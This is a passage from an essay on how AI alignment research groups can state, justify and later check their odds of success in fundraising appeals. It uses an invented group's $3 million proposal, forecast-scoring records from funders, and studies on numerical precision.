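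Outside forecasts are a poor substitute unless they cover the same event. The prediction-market question *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* is a poor check on Christiano's 10% for ARC's most ambitious goals. It can resolve to yes if the research agenda fails but a by-product turns out to be useful, or if Christiano publicly claims that the work substantially advanced alignment. Someone who agreed with the 10% could sensibly give this question much higher odds.

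Even matched figures from working researchers would leave out people removed by selection. Funders have the proposals they rejected, so they could ask those applicants what odds they had privately given their projects. Selection would explain much of the moderation if the rejected applicants mostly gave 1% or 2%, and much less if they gave the same 10% to 30% as everybody else. This would still leave out people who never applied.

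## Stating and checking success odds

A researcher could compare private and published odds much more easily if groups wrote their private ones down first. A group that wants to keep its own appeal honest can start the same way:

1. Write down the odds before choosing a fundraising target.
2. Say which of the four probabilities each number is.
3. Give a range around the best guess, and the conditions it depends on.
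4. Give the odds of the same result without the donation.
5. Name dated milestones, and how far each would raise or lower the odds.
6. Publish the new odds after each date, whichever way they move.

### Rewriting "a 20% chance of solving the problem"

The Larch Group, an invented research group, wants $3 million to train AI systems to admit when they have broken an instruction. In the first draft of its proposal, the group claims "a 20% chance of solving the problem".

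Before discussing the budget, the group's five researchers each write down what they think "the problem" is and how likely they are to solve it. The founder, who came up with the 20%, meant getting the method to work on a large AI model by the end of 2028. Nobody in the group thinks this would solve alignment. Their estimates for the founder's narrower goal are 8%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. The group uses the median, 15%, and sends a dated copy of all five estimates to a board member.

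This stops the group from picking a sum and then looking for odds that justify it. It takes an afternoon, and the group may find that the project isn't worth funding. Everyone knows a fundraiser is coming, though, so they may still write down hopeful numbers.

The group can now give separate estimates for its project odds (15%) and its solution odds (40%). If it publishes both, readers are less likely to confuse them, but the group loses an exciting headline.

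The most painful step is probably estimating what would happen without the donation. Larch could keep two people on with the money it has, and they would have about a 5% chance of reaching the same goal. The $3 million therefore raises project odds by 10 percentage points rather than 15. Larch guesses that another team would have reached the goal anyway in a fifth of those extra successes, which leaves 8 points. It also guesses that a working method would raise solution odds by one percentage point.

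| | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project odds with the donation | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Project odds without it | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| Extra chance of success, in points | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| The same, allowing for other teams | 4 | 8 | 12.8 |
| Rise in solution odds if the method works, in points | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Difference made, in points | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The best guess is that the money raises the chance of a solution from 40% to 40.08%. That increase is 1/250 of what a reader who trusted the first draft would have expected. The low and high columns assume that every guess is wrong in the same direction, so the true value is more likely to be near the middle than the width of the range suggests.

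All these figures assume that Larch can hire three more researchers by June 2027. If Larch doesn't state this assumption, it could later use a failed hire as an excuse. Stating it also lets donors adjust the forecast. If Larch has an 80% chance of making the hires, and a 5% chance of success with two people if it doesn't, the 15% falls to 13%. But a group can list so many conditions that no failure would count against its forecast, so it should list only a few that donors can check.

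Milestones let donors learn more about a project's odds before 2028. Larch thinks there is an even chance that its method will work on small models by 30 September 2027. If it does, the project's odds of success rise to 25%, and if it doesn't, they fall to 5%. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these odds must average to today's figure, and they do: half of 25% plus half of 5% is 15%. A group that would raise its odds after a success but not lower them after a failure is either mistaken or misleading donors.

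Milestones with roughly even odds are the most informative. If the whole project fails, donors will learn very little about whether 15% was a fair estimate of its chances, since a project with a true chance of 5% would usually fail too. However, milestones may lead staff to work towards whatever has a deadline, even when something else has become more important.

The finished appeal might read:

> We want AI systems to admit when they have broken an instruction. If we raise $3 million and can hire three more researchers by June 2027, we think we have about a 15% chance (range 8% to 25%) of getting a large model to do this reliably by the end of 2028. Without the money, the chance is about 5%. Success would not solve alignment. We put the chance that anybody solves it in time at about 40%, and our best guess is that your money would add 0.08 percentage points to that (range 0.02 to 0.26).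 By 30 September 2027 we will know whether the method works on small models. If it doesn't, our 15% estimate will fall to 5%. If it does, the estimate will rise to 25%, and we will ask an outside team to repeat the result on a model of their choice by 30 June 2028. Success in that second test would raise the estimate to 45%, and failure would lower it to 5%. We think each test is about as likely to succeed as to fail, and we will count a late result as a failure. We will publish the new odds within a month of each date.

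A cautious donor could offer part of the $3 million now and the rest if the first test succeeds. The promise to publish may be awkward for Larch, which could have to report bad news in September 2027 just as it starts its next fundraiser.

### Forecasts that funders have scored

Years ago, Coefficient's staff began estimating the odds that their grants would achieve specific results by a set date. One gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by the start of 2018. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that they had made 2,850 such predictions by March 2022 and scored 743 of them. Events given odds of 10% or less had an average forecast of 6%, and 12% of them happened. Only slightly more than half of the events given odds above 90% happened, but there were just eight such events.

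The staff's forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.217. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so zero is perfect and always saying 50% would score 0.25. The staff's odds were mostly about right on average, but they weren't very good at telling in advance which grants would reach their milestones. Prieto notes that most forecasts took seconds or minutes to make, and that the person who made a prediction usually scored it too. A reader suggested that staff might have inflated some of the very confident forecasts to sell a grant to colleagues. If so, the pressure to distort odds also exists inside a funder.

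GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 198 scored forecasts out of 660. GiveWell was slightly too optimistic about things it thought likely and slightly too pessimistic about things it thought unlikely. For example, events it put at 10–20% had an average forecast of 17% but happened 25% of the time. Neither funder's record supports automatically marking down every low forecast. But many of these forecasts were about hiring, deadlines and renewals, so they aren't a reason to raise Larch's 15% for a research breakthrough.

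GiveWell also found that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timing. It once gave a 60% chance that a water programme would still look cost-effective by April 2023, but it couldn't score the forecast because it didn't have enough new data by then to update its analysis. Larch avoids this problem by counting a late result as a failure.

A funder can survive publishing revised estimates, even when doing so is embarrassing. GiveWell's *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* raised the estimate of deaths prevented by a $17 million vaccination grant from 4,300 to 7,900 and lowered the estimate for part of a vitamin A grant from 2,200 to 450. Twelve days after publishing the review, GiveWell found a mistake in it and added an explanation.

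The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has publicly graded its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that, on quantitative measures, progress that year was about 65% as fast as predicted. The group also admitted an error in a published graph and named the measures it would watch next. The forecasts were about AI, not the group's own success, so a miss didn't mean that donors had wasted their money.

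An easier method is to ask grantees to grade themselves. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which runs a grants programme, published the scores its grantees gave their own projects in *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*. Scores were out of ten, and five meant the project was going about as well as expected. But grantees can set their expectations low, and many hadn't replied by the time the update was published. Some had missed the request in their spam folders, but others may have had nothing good to report.

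### What a donor can ask

Each step in the writing procedure gives the donor something to check.

| Question for the group | Reason to worry |
|---|---|
| When did you settle on these odds, and who saw them? | The group chose the budget first |
| What exactly has this chance of happening, and by when? | The answer is "solving the problem" |
| What do the odds assume? | No plausible result would count against them |
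| What happens if I don't give? | The answer leaves out other teams and funders |
| What would change the odds, and by how much? | Success would raise them but failure wouldn't lower them |
| What odds did you give last time, and what happened? | The group mentions only its successes |

Readers asked MIRI questions like the last one under its 2025 appeal. One wanted a list of its outputs and spending over several years, and suggested that for projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could at least give the hours spent and say whether the work was still going on. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that MIRI wanted to stay free to try unusual things that each had a small chance of working. The employee said MIRI was mainly looking for donors happy to fund that, and that donors who wanted a specific product should give it less.

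A reader then asked which projects had been big successes, and how MIRI could tell that they had met their goals and that the goals were worth meeting. The reader also asked which failures had still been good bets at the time, how MIRI had divided its budget, and what the record implied about the team's competence and its odds of success on future projects.

The employee counted MIRI's early research on agents and its book as clear successes. The employee thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, even though it had produced essentially nothing. The employee also thought that the odds of success MIRI staff gave one another were fairly accurate, and that smaller, clearer projects had succeeded more often. But MIRI planned to try things unlike anything it had done before, so the employee couldn't offer outsiders useful comparisons for judging them.

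MIRI deserves credit for admitting that a major project produced nothing. But unless someone wrote down the odds beforehand, a donor can't tell a good bet that failed from a bad one. The employee's remark about accurate odds suggests a better answer to the reader's last question. Even if MIRI's projects are all different, a donor can check whether about 30% of the projects that staff gave a 30% chance of success did succeed.

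A donor can catch a large exaggeration with tens of forecasts rather than hundreds. Suppose a group gives each of its milestones an 80% chance when the real figure is 60%. By its own estimate, it should hit about 16 of 20 independent milestones, but its real chance of hitting at least 16 is only about 5%. With five milestones, it should hit four, and its real chance of hitting at least four is 34%, so a record that short is weak evidence.

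### Should groups publish numbers at all?

Many people think a figure like 15% gives a false impression of precision. One textbook on intelligence analysis includes the question of what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction. To test this, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, took 888,328 forecasts of world events by 1,832 volunteers, rounded each to the middle of a broad category, and measured how much worse its Brier score became.

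Scores got 31% worse on average with two categories, roughly "likely" and "unlikely", and 12% worse with three. With the seven defined phrases that US intelligence agencies use, they got less than 1% worse, though the best forecasters' scores got 6% worse. So for most people a well-defined scale of words is nearly as accurate as percentages.

But Brier scores barely reflect a loss of precision that matters to donors. The seven-phrase scale uses "remote" for anything from 1% to 5%, and the score hardly changes if someone says 3% when the true chance is 1%. To a donor, a project with a 5% chance of success is worth five times as much as the same project with a 1% chance. Groups whose projects are unlikely to succeed therefore have the most to gain from using numbers. The study's forecasts were also made only 76 days ahead on average, so the study can't show that people can tell 10% from 15%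 for a research project two years away.

*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2023) recommends keeping the exact estimate for distant or uncertain events and saying how much it might change with more thought or evidence. If a later calculation multiplies by the estimate, rounding it from 12% down to 10% lowers the result by a sixth, though the rounding may look modest.

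Vague words also let people hear what they want to hear. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at about 30%, but in writing they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", as Friedman and colleagues recount. Kennedy took this as encouraging, though the general who wrote the report had expected readers to understand "not too good". After a failure, nobody can prove either reading wrong, so a donor can't hold a group to a phrase like "a real chance". In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found many long-range forecasts that were too imprecise to judge.

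Giving a range probably does little harm to a group's credibility. In eleven of twelve studies in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice…* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023), people followed advice, mostly about sports scores, at least as often when it came with a range. In the first experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), a numerical range made no clear difference to trust in a figure such as the number of unemployed. Saying only that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower" reduced trust much more. But *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* mentions a study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths given as a range.

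The worry that candid groups will lose money to less candid ones is harder to answer. In a follow-up study that Exley described on VoxEU, people gave less to charities with lower success rates, and the drop was larger when they could use the figures as an excuse not to give. Larch's 0.08 points will look small beside a rival's "20% chance of solving the problem", and some donors won't ask what the rival means. MIRI also roughly tripled its reserves after its appeal, helped by two very large gifts, even though its public answers about its record were incomplete. Its largest donors may have asked their own questions in private.

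Funders could remove most of this disadvantage by asking every applicant for the same figures, which few funders do now. If donors also assumed that any group not publishing its odds had poor ones, groups with better odds would have a reason to publish theirs. But this works only if somebody checks the odds against the results, because otherwise the group most willing to exaggerate will publish the highest odds.

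A group that can't publish everything could start with dated milestones and their odds. These are less likely to put donors off than a difference of 0.08 points, and within a few years the group would have a record to show the next funder.
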